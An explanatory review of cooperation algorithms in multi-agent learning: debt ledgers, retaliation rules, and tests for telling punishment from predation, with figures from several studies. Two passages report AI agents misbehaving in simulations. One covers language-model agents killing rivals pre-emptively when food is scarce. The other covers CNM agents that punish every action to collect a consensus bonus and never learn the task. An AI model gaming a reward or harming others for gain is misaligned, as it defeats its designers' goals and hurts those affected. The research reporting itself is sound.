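Before the game, two learners train together under two reward schemes. When each receives the sum of both players' rewards, they learn a cooperative policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. When each receives only its own reward, they learn a defecting policy. The agent then enters a game with an unknown partner, starts with a balance W of zero, and cooperates. At each step of a cooperative phase it does the following:

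1. It compares the partner's move with the one the cooperative policy would have made. If they match, the debit D for that step is zero.
2. If they differ, it simulates a batch of games that continue from the partner's actual move and another batch that continue from the cooperative move, with both players cooperating afterwards. D is the difference in the partner's average total reward.
3. It adds D to W.
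4. If W is above a threshold T, it uses further simulations to find a number of turns k long enough that the partner will lose more than αW, where α is greater than 1.
5. It resets W to zero, follows the defecting policy for k turns, and then cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

In symbols,

D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*),

where Q is the partner's expected future reward in situation s, a is the partner's move and a* is the cooperative one. The length k must satisfy

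V(cooperation) − V(k turns of defection, then cooperation) > αW,

where V is the partner's expected future reward from the current position. The published pseudocode has αT in place of αW in one line, which would make the penalty the same size however large the offence. The accompanying explanation scales it with the debit.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the algorithm in Coins, a game on a five-by-five board where each player has their own colour of coin. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking one of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2. Suppose each theft gains the partner 1, the threshold T is 2.5 and the multiplier α is 2. After two thefts the partner's total gain, W, is 2, which is below T, so the agent still cooperates. The third theft raises W to 3, so the agent defects until the partner has lost more than α times W, which is 6. If each turn of defection lowers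 the partner's reward by 0.15, the penalty lasts 41 turns.

Raising T makes the agent more tolerant of errors in its own estimates but lets the partner take more before the agent retaliates. Raising α makes cheating less attractive but makes each false alarm more harmful. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that a fully informed partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent is cooperating, provided there is no noise or estimation error and mutual defection is bad enough for the partner. In the proof, the gain from any single deviation has an upper limit, and some finite penalty exceeds it.

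The algorithm's rival in the experiments was Grim, which defects for the rest of the game as soon as the partner makes any move that the cooperative policy would not have made. These were the average rewards in Coins:

| Strategy | Paired with itself | Earned by a partner that always cooperates | Earned by a partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 68 | 109 |
| Always defect | 2 | −56 | 2 |
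| Approximate Markov tit for tat | 63 | 65 | 32 |
| Grim | 2 | −56 | 3 |

Grim did no better than constant defection, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of permanent penalties, because Grim also judges moves instead of gains. A partner that takes an unexpected route to its own coin gains nothing from the change, so its debit averages zero, but Grim treats the detour as a defection and never cooperates again.

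The ledger has two weaknesses. Its debit measures the partner's gain and ignores the agent's loss, so a partner that gives up reward to hurt the agent incurs no debt. The ledger also doesn't record whether a penalty was deserved. If Ana and Ben both use the algorithm and Ben penalises her, Ana records his gain as a new debit, and if it passes her threshold she penalises him in return, much as in tit for tat. The score of 63 out of a possible 68 suggests that such retaliation did little damage in Coins.

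Lerer and Peysakhovich also paired a fixed "teacher" with a selfish reinforcement learner that started from scratch. It learned to exploit a teacher that always cooperated, but it learned to cooperate with one that used approximate Markov tit for tat, and in that case both earned more. The researchers could not repeat this result in a modified game of Pong because training became unstable.

A debt can also fade without being repaid. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) built agents that earn a bonus for matching their partner's "niceness", a running total in which older acts count for less. With a discount of 10% a step, for example, a theft has about a third of its original weight after ten steps. These agents did not need cooperative and defecting policies prepared in advance, and they cooperated more in Coins than selfish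 learners did. They did not reach the near-perfect cooperation of approximate Markov tit for tat, but Eccles and colleagues gave no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game.

### A balance that runs both ways

In the 2017 algorithm, a programmer decides when the agent must retaliate. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) instead rewarded their agent, the Reciprocator, for settling accounts and let it learn how.

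At each step the Reciprocator estimates two effects. The first, x, is how much the partner's move changed the Reciprocator's expected return, compared with the average over the moves the partner usually makes in that situation. The second, y, is the same quantity in the other direction, the Reciprocator's effect on the partner. The balance B then changes by the difference:

B(t) = B(t − 1) + x(t) − y(t).

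A negative balance means that the partner has done more harm than it has suffered. The Reciprocator's bonus is

R(t) = B(t − 1) × y(t),

which is positive when it helps a partner with a positive balance or hurts one with a negative balance. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the bonus by a weight they chose by hand and added it to the ordinary reward.

In the donation game, if we count only immediate payoffs and each agent has so far helped half the time, a recipient expects 1.5 on average. Help is therefore worth 1.5 more than usual, and a refusal 1.5 less.

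| Round | Partner | Reciprocator | x | y | Bonus | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Helps | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | Helps | Refuses | +1.5 | −1.5 | +4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Helps | Helps | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |

In round 2 the Reciprocator gains a bonus of 4.5 by refusing and would have lost 4.5 by helping. Its refusal and the partner's help bring the balance back to zero, so further retaliation earns no bonus. If the partner had refused again in round 2, the new harm would have cancelled the penalty and left the balance at −3.

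In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2, two ordinary learners scored −1.98 each and two Reciprocators −1.06. An ordinary learner paired with a Reciprocator also learned to cooperate, scoring −1.06 to the Reciprocator's −1.03. The least favourable opponent was an algorithm that had practised steering other learners over thousands of training runs, which scored −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06. In Coins, two Reciprocators collected about 8 points each per 32 steps, compared with about 2 in the published results of an earlier method that models how its opponent learns. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that giving both players the bonus arguably turns the dilemma into a cooperative game, so the pairings with ordinary learners are better evidence that the ledger itself changes a partner's behaviour.

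The Reciprocator compares a partner's actions with that partner's own habits, so predictable refusals add little to the partner's debt. If Ben always refuses, his refusals match the Reciprocator's prediction, x is zero, and his debt stops growing. Zhou and colleagues slow this down by estimating habits from several past episodes. In their experiments, the opposite problem appeared once an ordinary learner had become a reliable cooperator. Its help no longer earned credit, the bonus faded, and the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner. The learner then defected more often, the bonus returned, and the Reciprocator went back to cooperating, after which the cycle repeated.

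### Retaliation without seeing the other's rewards

Both algorithms use information about the partner's rewards, which an agent outside a laboratory would seldom have. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that observes only its own reward. It guesses how a move affects its partner by predicting the partner's response, then evaluating the result with its own value estimates as if the two had swapped places. Its cooperative policy adds this guess to its own expected reward, and its defecting policy subtracts it.

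The ledger measures what the agent lost. At each step, δ is the value the agent would have expected from a cooperative partner minus the value it expects after the partner's actual move. The tally is

G(t) = max{0, G(t − 1) + δ(t)}.

When the tally G passes a threshold, the agent uses the defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets G to zero and returns to cooperation. The partner's good behaviour reduces G, but never below zero, so the partner can't save up credit for a later offence.

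Suppose that in the donation game a cooperative partner helps nine times in ten, so the agent expects an average payoff of 2.7. A refusal then adds 2.7 to G, and each act of help subtracts 0.3. If the threshold is 5, a single refusal does not trigger the penalty, and nine acts of help erase it. Two refusals trigger the penalty if at most one act of help comes between them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that used only the cooperative policy earned 0.7 a round, while the standard reinforcement learner paired with it earned 3.7. When the agent used the ledger to switch policies, it and a standard learner reached a combined reward of 5.99 out of a possible 6, even with both learning from scratch. Two standard learners paired with each other had a combined reward of 2.

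Results were less clear in CleanUp-Lite, a small grid world where apples grow only if somebody clears dirt from a river. Only picking apples earns a reward, and either agent can zap the other out of the game for five rounds. Morri and colleagues counted the zaps by their agent over the whole of training, with these averages over five runs:

| Pairing | Zaps attempted | Zaps that hit | Combined reward at the end |
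|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard learners | Not reported | Not reported | 14 |
| Cooperative policy only, with a standard learner | 31,000 | 6,000 | 18 |
| Switching agent, with a standard learner | 60,000 | 12,000 | 16 |

When two copies of the cooperative agent played each other, they attempted only 11,000 zaps. The switching agent's partner cleaned more dirt than the other standard learners, 189 units compared with about 160, so retaliation may have pushed it to do its share. But a partner that is out of the game can't clean, and the extra zapping did not raise the combined reward above the purely cooperative agent's. All these figures varied widely between runs, and the differences in reward are within that variation. The ledger also can't explain every zap, since the agent without one attempted 31,000.

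### Sizing a debt by the harm

The online essay *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* warns against a policy that subtracts the partner's welfare. It argues that a wronged agent should look for ways to repair the harm and prevent a repetition, and never for ways to make the wrongdoer worse off as an end in itself. The wrongdoer should bear some or all of the burden of repair, which also gives it a reason not to offend.

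The essay borrows two measures of the debt from law. Restitution measures what one party gained at another's expense, and damages measure the loss one party caused another. In the donation game these give different numbers, since a refusal leaves the donor 1 better off and the recipient 3 worse off. Approximate Markov tit for tat starts from the donor's gain, while reciprocal Q-augmentation starts from the recipient's loss.

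Repair can also be much less wasteful than retaliation. When Ana fails to help in round 2 and Ben refuses her in round 3, his refusal clears the debt, but two gifts are lost and each ends those two rounds with 2 instead of the usual 4. If Ana could instead clear the debt by making one extra gift to Ben, and both then helped as normal in round 3, each would end with 4, because the extra gift takes 1 from Ana and gives Ben 3, which exactly undoes her failure.

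For deliberate harms, the essay bases compensation on what the victim would have accepted in advance. If one agent can gain $100,000 by causing another to lose $20,000, the victim might ask for $60,000, which is the $20,000 back plus half of the remaining $80,000. The author would allow agents to impose such losses without asking only if the losses are reversible and the agents do reverse them. A commenter pointed out that a business owes nothing to a competitor whose customers it wins by serving them better, and the author agreed. A ledger therefore first needs a rule for which losses count.

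The essay also proposes that third parties enforce debts. If Bob owes Carol, Alice can take the debt into account when she deals with Bob, which makes him more likely to pay. This makes the debt part of indirect reciprocity, but it requires a shared register. Without one, Alice and Dia could each collect Carol's 3 units from Bob, and he would pay 6. The essay gives governments the job of making it common knowledge how much debt each action creates and how others will enforce it.

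One commenter objected that victims rarely catch some kinds of thief, so a thief who repays only the discovered thefts makes a profit. In the donation game, if observers detect one refusal in five, a donor who refuses five times saves 5. To cancel that gain, the donor must owe at least 5 for the one proven harm of 3, which means five extra gifts worth 15 to the victim. The multiplier α in Lerer and Peysakhovich's algorithm could raise the penalty to this level. But the commenter added that many thieves could not pay such a sum and that societies then punish them by other means. The essay's proposal that everyone carry liability insurance could help the victims of offenders who can't pay, although it weakens the deterrent unless premiums rise with bad conduct.

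Second, some harm cannot be repaired. The author had already conceded that no payment makes up for destroying an irreplaceable work of art, but held that whoever destroyed it should still pay what they can. A ledger therefore has to close such a debt at some agreed figure.

The third objection was that the essay's examples give both sides enough power to enforce fairness. If Alice alone decides how to split $100 and will never face consequences, a selfish Alice keeps it all. The author accepted this and replied that even selfish agents have reason to pool resources and build institutions that enforce good treatment, because they benefit from those institutions. This explains why agents of similar strength might do so, but not why a much stronger agent would join. Both sides argued from examples, and neither tested its claims.

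### When every witness is a creditor

Younger (2005), in *Violence and Revenge in Egalitarian Societies*, simulated agents that could collect debts only by killing the debtor. A hundred agents lived on a grid with five sources of food, where they shared, stole, mated and died. Each kept a tally for every other agent, which rose by the amount of food that agent gave it and fell by the amount that agent stole from it. Every witness from a victim's group lowered the killer's tally by 4,000 points. Agents who met averaged their tallies, so grievances spread by gossip. In runs with revenge, an agent attacked anyone it met who had a negative tally, and the weaker fighter died.

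Without violence, the population survived for ten lifetimes in all 20 runs. It survived in 9 of 20 runs when theft could turn violent but nobody took revenge, and in 7 of 20 with revenge. The difference of two runs between the last two conditions could easily be chance.

Tolerance, meaning how negative a tally had to be before an agent attacked, had a bigger effect. Younger varied it in a version of the simulation that exempted relatives and females from violence.

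| Tally that triggers revenge | Populations that survived | Deaths due to revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 35% | 9% |
| Below −25 | 70% | 5% |
| Below −400 | 85% | 0.8% |
| No revenge | 80% | 0% |

A single theft added at most 100 points of debt, and gossip with an agent who had no grievance halved that. Even agents with a low threshold therefore tolerated many small thefts. Survival at the other thresholds ranged from 55% to 80% with no clear trend, so these runs support some tolerance but don't show how much is best.

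Tolerance did not protect agents from large debts. In one run with a threshold of −3,200, revenge attacks killed one agent in the first 28,000 steps, then 22 within 100 steps. Under Younger's rules, an avenger incurs the same 4,000-point penalty as any other killer, so retaliation is never justified, and one death can create several new creditors who each seek to kill in return. Chains of revenge ended when nobody saw a killing. When Younger reversed the rule so that killing improved an agent's reputation and only theft could create a debt, survival rose from 35% to 80%.

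More populations survived when agents avoided anyone with a negative tally than when they took revenge. With avoidance, 95% survived, but hunger rose from 17% of deaths to 45% because agents who kept apart shared less food. Younger's agents follow fixed rules and don't learn, and their only penalty is death, so we can infer little from these percentages about ledgers with milder penalties.

### Bounded and permanent penalties

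In the donation game, a permanent penalty is not necessarily a stronger deterrent than a temporary one. Suppose a player values the next round at a fraction d of the current one and considers refusing to donate once, which saves 1.

| Response to the refusal | What the offender loses | Deters the refusal if |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse forever | 2 in every later round | d is above 1/3 |
| Both refuse for one round | 2 once | d is above 1/2 |
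| The offender helps for one round and gets nothing back | 3 once | d is above 1/3 |

Contrite tit for tat, in the last row, deters players as impatient as those permanent refusal deters, because an offender has to make amends as well as go without help. The same threshold of patience determines whether an offender would rather make amends than stay in bad standing.

The two penalties have very different effects when players make mistakes. If 5% of attempts to help fail, a pair that never forgives has its first failure after about ten rounds on average and then stops cooperating for good. A contrite pair goes on to complete about 91% of possible gifts. In the turn-taking simulations of *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), noise inevitably drove Grim into permanent defection, while a strategy that quickly returned to cooperation made up more than half the population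 in the cooperative equilibrium. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) also favours limited retaliation over Grim in games where players occasionally make mistakes and can revise their choices until a deadline.

A bounded penalty always gives a determined defector another chance. In an endless game, approximate Markov tit for tat would return to cooperation after every penalty and lose a little each time. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest increasing α after each penalty, so that repeat offenders face longer and longer ones. A permanent label for aggressors would stop the losses sooner, but an agent labeled by mistake could never clear it.

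## How can punishment be told apart from predation?

A debt ledger can set the size of a penalty only after somebody has decided that an attack was a penalty. That decision is difficult in Harvest, the simulated orchard, because agents use the same beam for every attack. If Ben removes Ana to stop her stripping a tree, he has punished over-harvesting. If she has been leaving enough apples for more to grow back and he removes her to pick them himself, that is predation, because he harmed her for gain and she had done nothing wrong. A ledger of actions would record only that Ben fired at Ana in both cases.

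Norms such as standing excuse a donor who refuses to help a bad recipient, and they could in principle excuse attacks in the same way. But a donor who refuses saves only c, the amount it would have given up to help, whereas an attacker may take everything the target has. If a norm excuses every attack on a bad agent, a predator can attack a rich agent and keep its own good reputation, as long as the target is already labelled bad or the predator can persuade others to label it bad.

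### Four tests

Observers could ask whether the target had done something wrong, whether the harm was proportionate, whether the attacker profited, and whether the group approves. Each test sometimes gives the wrong answer.

One test is whether the target had done something wrong first. This follows from the definition of predation, but a predator can wait for an excuse. If Ana takes one apple too many from a rich tree, Ben can remove her and then strip the tree himself. The test can also excuse offenders who hit back. When a free rider retaliates against a punisher, an observer who checks only the previous move will see a real attack and excuse the retaliation. Wolff's *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* modelled a social dilemma in which players can retaliate against those who punish them. Retaliation evolved, and punishment could not stabilise full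 cooperation once mutation kept introducing new strategies.

Proportion is a poor guide when a predator takes only a little at a time. If Ben steals one unit from each of fifty neighbours, no single theft looks serious, yet he gains 50 units. Judging by proportion can also condemn a reasonable punisher, since a penalty may have to exceed the harm when most offences go undetected. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), a penalty that seems too harsh can make observers think the authority has motives other than justice. But observers judge the act and the punisher together, so people who already disagree about the act can disagree even more after seeing the same punishment.

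Profit is a misleading sign of predation because justified punishers often gain too. Ben has the tree to himself while Ana is away, even if he removed her only to save it. A victim who takes back stolen food also gains from the attack. Some gains arrive much later. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* suggests that punishment that initially leaves the punisher worse off may benefit them later by giving them a reputation that deters future attacks, if others can find out about past punishments.

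Observers also need a baseline for judging whether an agent has profited. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the example of two prisoners, one of whom serves five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. Five years is the betrayer's best possible outcome and three is the partner's worst, even though the betrayer serves longer. Demir and colleagues therefore compare each agent's result with its own range of possible outcomes. Methods that compare raw rewards can penalise an agent for cooperating.

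Group approval doesn't reliably distinguish punishment from predation, because a group can approve of either. If nine agents in an orchard agree to remove every newcomer and a tenth arrives, 90% of the population approves of attacking an agent that hasn't touched a tree.

Combining the tests helps with some cases but not all.

| Attack | Had Ana done wrong? | Was the harm in proportion? | Did Ben profit? | Does the group approve? |
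|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben removes Ana to stop her stripping a tree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben waits for Ana to take one apple too many, then removes her to get her tree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben removes Ana, a newcomer, as local custom demands | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ben pays to harm Ana because she shares more than he does | No | No | No | No |

The top two rows have the same answers, although only one row describes an honest enforcer. A longer record could tell them apart. Suppose Ben has seen twenty agents over-harvest, ten at rich trees and ten at nearly bare ones. If he fired at nine in each group, he was probably enforcing a rule. If he fired at nine of the ten at rich trees and only one of the others, he was probably after the apples.

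In the bottom row, Ben has no wrong to punish and gains nothing, so his attack is neither punishment in the ordinary sense nor predation as defined here. Experiments described below show that people make such attacks.

### Learning what the group punishes

Programmers can avoid choosing a test themselves by having agents learn one from each other's punishments. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2023), all agents can see who punishes whom and in what circumstances. Each agent uses these events to train a classifier that predicts whether the group approves or disapproves of an act. The agent earns a bonus for punishing acts that its classifier marks as disapproved, and loses reward for punishing approved ones.

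Suppose an agent has seen others take a tree's last apple twenty times, and the group punished sixteen of those acts. Its classifier learns to predict punishment for this act, so the agent now gains by punishing it too, and other agents learn from those punishments. Vinitsky and colleagues found that social norms emerged among such agents and studied when those norms benefited the group.

The classifier has learned a version of the group approval test, and it has the same weakness. It would learn equally well from a population that punished newcomers sixteen times out of twenty, because its training data doesn't include whether the punished act harmed anyone.

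Another problem is that agents may pursue the bonus for its own sake. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, tested a method called CNM, which also gives agents a bonus for punishments that match the group's consensus. In Coins, a game where taking the other player's coins harms that player, both agents ended up punishing every action. They could earn the bonus without collecting any coins, and they never learned to collect them. With only two agents, each one's punishments also made up much of the evidence about what the other should punish.

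### Learning what does harm

Tang and colleagues proposed an alternative, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, or APC. An APC agent learns which of a partner's moves lower its own reward, and treats those moves as defections. It works as follows:

1. A neural network takes in what the agent can see and what everyone except the partner is doing. It then assigns a probability, σ, to each move the partner could make.
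2. Training pushes the network to put more probability on moves that would hurt the agent, while keeping the probabilities somewhat spread out.
3. A move counts as a defection if its probability is above the average for all available moves. With four moves, the threshold is 0.25.
4. The agent divides the move's probability by that of the most harmful move to get a penalty weight w between 0 and 1.
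5. With probability p, the agent applies the penalty, paying wc itself while the partner loses wδ. It lowers p if earlier penalties have not reduced the partner's defections.

In symbols, the network learns to maximise the expected value of

−r + βH,

where r is the agent's own reward, H measures how spread out the probabilities are, and β sets the importance of H. Suppose the network gives four moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first gets the full penalty and the second gets 0.3/0.5, or 60% of it. The other two get none.

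Tang and colleagues tested whether smaller contributions drew heavier penalties in a public goods game where players could contribute 1, 0.2, 0.1 or 0 units. The penalty weights were 0, 0.70, 0.79 and 1 respectively, so the agents had learned to rank the offences by severity without anyone telling them which contributions were too small.

The same kind of game shows how large the fine has to be. Five players each have 1 unit, and the game triples contributions and splits the total equally, so a player who contributes the unit gets back 0.6 of it and loses 0.4. If the other four players each fine a free rider δ, a player does better by contributing when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In simulations, learners needed somewhat larger fines. They cooperated fully at δ = 0.3 or higher for every punishment cost tested, but at δ = 0.2 they did so only if punishing cost 0.4 or less.

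Tang and colleagues tested how much the learned judgements mattered by replacing the trained network with one with random settings. They also tested a version that always punished the defections it detected. The table shows the group's total reward in four simulated worlds.

| World | Full method | Random judgements | Always punishes detected defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
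| Clearing snow that blocks everyone | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Hunting stags together or hares alone | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Foraging with forbidden berries | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Almost all the benefit came from punishing the right moves. The adjustable probability made little difference because agents trained together soon stopped defecting, leaving few offences to punish. Several standard learning methods had an extra action for punishment but failed to use it well.

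APC measures severity only relative to the other available moves. If a partner's most harmful move reduces the agent's reward by just 0.01, the network can still learn to give that move the highest probability, and so the full penalty. A penalty based on the size of the loss would avoid this problem.

APC also doesn't check whether the target of an attack did something wrong first. Suppose Ana is stripping a tree in Harvest and Ben removes her. Ana collects no apples while she is away, so her network would learn to treat Ben's attack as a defection whether or not she deserved it. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by keeping the penalty separate from the moves that the network evaluates. In the simulated worlds, the punisher also loses as much as the target, and the penalty doesn't remove anyone from the game, so an agent can't use it to get rid of competitors. This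 penalty design is sound, but it doesn't show that APC could evaluate a weapon with several uses.

### Blaming whoever attacked first

Another approach is to record who started a conflict. An informal simulation posted on an online forum does this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where players with more points have more power over the payoffs, and a player dies if its points fall to zero. A player gets an aggressor label by defecting first against someone who doesn't have one. Defecting against a labelled aggressor doesn't count as aggression.

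Three of the strategies respond differently to power and past aggression:

- **Opportunist** defects against weaker players and plays tit for tat otherwise.
- **Enforcer** plays tit for tat but defects at the start of a match with a known aggressor.
- **Avenger** never forgives a player who defects against it, and also retaliates against aggressors who attacked somebody else.

With Avengers present, the strategies that never attack first won if the game lasted long enough. Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes outlasted everyone, even with Enforcers present. In a match between 50 Avengers and 50 Opportunists, about 25 Avengers and no Opportunists survived.

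The author then replaced the universal label with alliances. Players who cooperated became allies, and a player who attacked one of them became an enemy of all the victim's allies. In a "false-flag" test, observers blamed the victim for half of all first attacks. Opportunists won slightly more often and somewhat fewer peaceful players survived, but the peaceful alliance still usually won.

This resilience is surprising because, at that error rate, a single report contains no information about which of the two players attacked. But blame accumulates on a player that attacks repeatedly. If an Opportunist attacks ten players once each, observers blame it about five times and blame about five of the victims once each. The author similarly argues that habitual attackers eventually fail to shift the blame and lose their allies. But this mechanism would not protect a weak player whom ten different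 Opportunists attacked once each. Observers would blame that victim about five times too, and each attacker at most once.

The simulation uses fixed strategies, so Opportunists can't learn to attack less often, choose isolated victims or provoke others into striking first. Its author thinks the results have interesting real-world implications, but concedes that the set-up is fairly simple and may not apply to the real world. The simulation is best read as an illustration of how a first-attacker rule might work.

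### Robbing and fighting in a language-model society

A designer can also give attacks for gain and attacks without gain different names. In *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents live in a simulated hunter-gatherer society and need health points to survive. They can rob others, which transfers health to the attacker, or fight, which damages the target but gives the attacker no health. Both take the attacker some effort. Retaliation isn't automatic, so victims decide whether to respond.

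This separates direct gain from harm, but it doesn't make fighting a form of punishment. Zhou and colleagues gave each agent one of four kinds of instruction. Universal agents were told to help everyone and harm no one, reciprocal agents to help those who cooperate in return, kin-focused agents to care only about relatives, and selfish agents to care only about themselves. Each run began with two agents of each kind.

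When food was scarce, a few agents killed others. Selfish agents attacked each other because they regarded one another as deadly competitors. Kin-focused agents attacked selfish agents pre-emptively. The fight itself yields no health, but an attacker can still gain from the killing because one fewer competitor is looking for food. The profit test would miss this gain if it counted only the immediate transfer. Robbery can be equally ambiguous, since an agent might rob a thief to recover its own loss.

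The pre-emptive attacks also show what can happen when a ledger records agents' character instead of their conduct. In the scarce-food runs, agents could see each other's moral type, so a kin-focused agent could attack a selfish one for what it might do, before it had done any harm. Such an attack is not retaliation under the definitions used here.

Four runs are too few to show how such attacks affect survival. Reciprocal agents lasted to step 80 in three of the runs, selfish agents in one, and kin-focused agents in none. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the killings contributed to this pattern, but also describe them as rare. The agents were told whom to care about, so the runs don't show which attitudes language models would adopt on their own.

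### People who punish cooperators

When Ben pays to harm Ana for sharing more than he does, his attack is called antisocial punishment. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) studied it in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, a public goods experiment with students in sixteen cities. After seeing each other's contributions, players could pay 1 unit to take 3 away from another member of their group. People punished free riders in every city. In some cities, they also frequently punished members who had contributed as much as they had or more, which cancelled much of the benefit of allowing punishment. In *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, Bryson, Mitchell and Powers credit the experiment with first reporting this variation between cultures.

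None of these attackers profited directly, so the profit test would not have identified any of them as predators. Revenge is one plausible motive. A free rider who has just lost 3 units may suspect a generous member of taking them and pay to strike back. Most of the group would then consider the attack unprovoked, even though the free rider meant it as retaliation.

The review *Punishment* points out that most studies finding that punishment raises cooperation prevent targets from retaliating, for example by changing the groups every round. It also describes a meta-analysis covering 18 societies, in which the possibility of punishment raised cooperation more in wealthy, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones. The same analysis found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. A designer who wants software agents to police each other should allow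 targets to retaliate during testing, because real targets may be able to.

### Enforcing rules that protect nobody

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) showed that learning agents can also come to reliably enforce a pointless rule. Reinforcement learners foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, so agents found it hard to learn which berry had harmed them. Any agent that ate a forbidden berry acquired a visible mark, and other agents earned a reward for punishing marked agents.

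In one version, the rule banned eating only the poisonous berry, while in another it also banned eating a harmless one. Agents under the broader rule learned to punish those who ate the harmless berry, and they learned to enforce and obey the ban on the poisonous berry sooner than agents under the narrower rule. The extra ban produced more offenders, which gave agents more practice at recognising and punishing them.

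A pointless rule may therefore help a group learn enforcement, but it makes enforcement poor evidence of wrongdoing. Agents that ate the harmless berry broke a recorded rule, and the whole population punished them. These attacks would count as punishment under both the prior-wrong test and the approval test. To find out whether the rule protected anyone, an observer would have to compare what happened to agents that ate each kind of berry. The punishers had no reason to make that comparison, because they earned the same kind of reward for enforcing either rule.

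### When a society approves of attacks on the weak

More information about others might seem to be a remedy for all these mistakes. Skaggs and Crandall (2026), in *Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies*, found that it can make some attacks more acceptable. They used the Junior High Game, in which each player divides a limited stock of tokens between helping others, attacking others and defending itself. Past exchanges make some players more powerful and create coalitions. Skaggs and Crandall asked which strategies could spread through a population under three conditions:

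| What players can observe | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only how society as a whole behaves | Players kept all their tokens for defence |
| Their own dealings with each partner | Cooperation thrived, but parasites survived |
| Dealings between other players too | Cooperation was the norm, with occasional attacks on weaker players |

A parasite uses all its tokens to attack one target until the target is too weak to be worth attacking, then moves on to another. When players knew only their own dealings, they could return help and retaliate against attackers, but parasites still settled at 30–40% of the population. This is probably because retaliation depends on the victim's strength, and each attack weakens the victim. Other players don't know about the attacks, so the parasite has no bad reputation when it approaches its next target.

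Information about other players' dealings removes that advantage. It lets players support each other in coalitions and respond to attacks on third parties, as in indirect reciprocity, but it also lets them see who is weak and who has few friends. From some starting conditions, societies settled on norms under which attacking weaker players was often advantageous. Skaggs and Crandall argue that richer information can legitimise such attacks. The approval test would then count them as justified, even though the targets had done nothing wrong.

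Societies dominated by exploiters often had the highest total productivity. A designer who compared ledgers only by total productivity could therefore choose one that encouraged predation. The comparison would also have to include the losses of the weakest members.

Like the forum simulation, the study compares fixed strategies instead of letting individual agents learn, and its results depend on which strategies the researchers included. The short published account gives no figure for how often attacks on the weak occurred. It therefore supports the claim that wider information can produce such norms, but can't be used to estimate how likely they are.

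### Stubborn punishers and thieves that learn

Punishers and predators also differ in how they should respond to experience. *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) analyses a game between a thief, who can steal or abstain, and a victim, who can punish a theft or let it pass. Suppose a theft transfers 1 unit from the victim to the thief, and the victim can give up 0.5 units to make the thief lose 2.

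| | Victim punishes theft | Victim lets theft pass |
|---|---|---|
| Thief steals | Thief −1, victim −1.5 | Thief +1, victim −1 |
| Thief abstains | Both 0 | Both 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes. In one, the victim would punish any theft, so the thief abstains. In the other, the victim never punishes, so the thief always steals. Once a theft has happened, punishing always makes the victim worse off by 0.5, so a victim that learns only from immediate results will learn to stop punishing. The benefit of punishment comes later, when the thief steals less, and a simple learner may not connect that benefit to the punishment.

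The outcome depends on whether the thief learns to stop stealing before the victim learns to stop punishing. Suppose the thief has 100 chances to steal and stops after ten punished thefts. A victim that always punishes loses 15 units over those ten thefts and nothing afterwards, while one that never punishes loses 100. A victim that stops punishing after five thefts loses 7.5 units and then another 95, for a total of 102.5, so a brief attempt at punishment is worse than none.

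A victim that always punishes loses 150 units over the 100 thefts if the thief always steals. With these numbers, always punishing beats never punishing only if more than about 37% of thieves can learn. Learning benefits thieves when victims vary. If half of all victims always punish and half never do, a thief that always steals breaks even on average. A thief that learns to avoid the punishers loses 10 to each of them but gains 100 from each of the others, for an average gain of 45.

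Morris and colleagues describe the same trade-off for both players. Flexibility lets a player adapt to different opponents, but in a competitive game it can also lead the player to learn behaviour that harms its own interests. They concluded from evolutionary analysis, reinforcement learning simulations and experiments with people that the balance depends on the game's learning dynamics.

*Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014), an earlier simulation study, shows how evolution can produce this combination. Its agents learned by Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. They reproduced according to the payoffs they earned, but they learned from inherited preferences that could evolve separately from those payoffs. They typically evolved a taste for punishing thieves that was too strong for experience to overcome. They also evolved a reluctance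 to steal, but it was weak enough to unlearn when victims didn't punish. An experiment with people found a similar pattern.

Persistence might help an observer distinguish a punisher from a predator. A predator has no reason to continue once its attacks stop benefiting it, while a committed punisher continues at a loss. But antisocial punishers also accept losses, so persistence shows only that the attacker isn't after immediate gain. The observer still needs to know what the target did.

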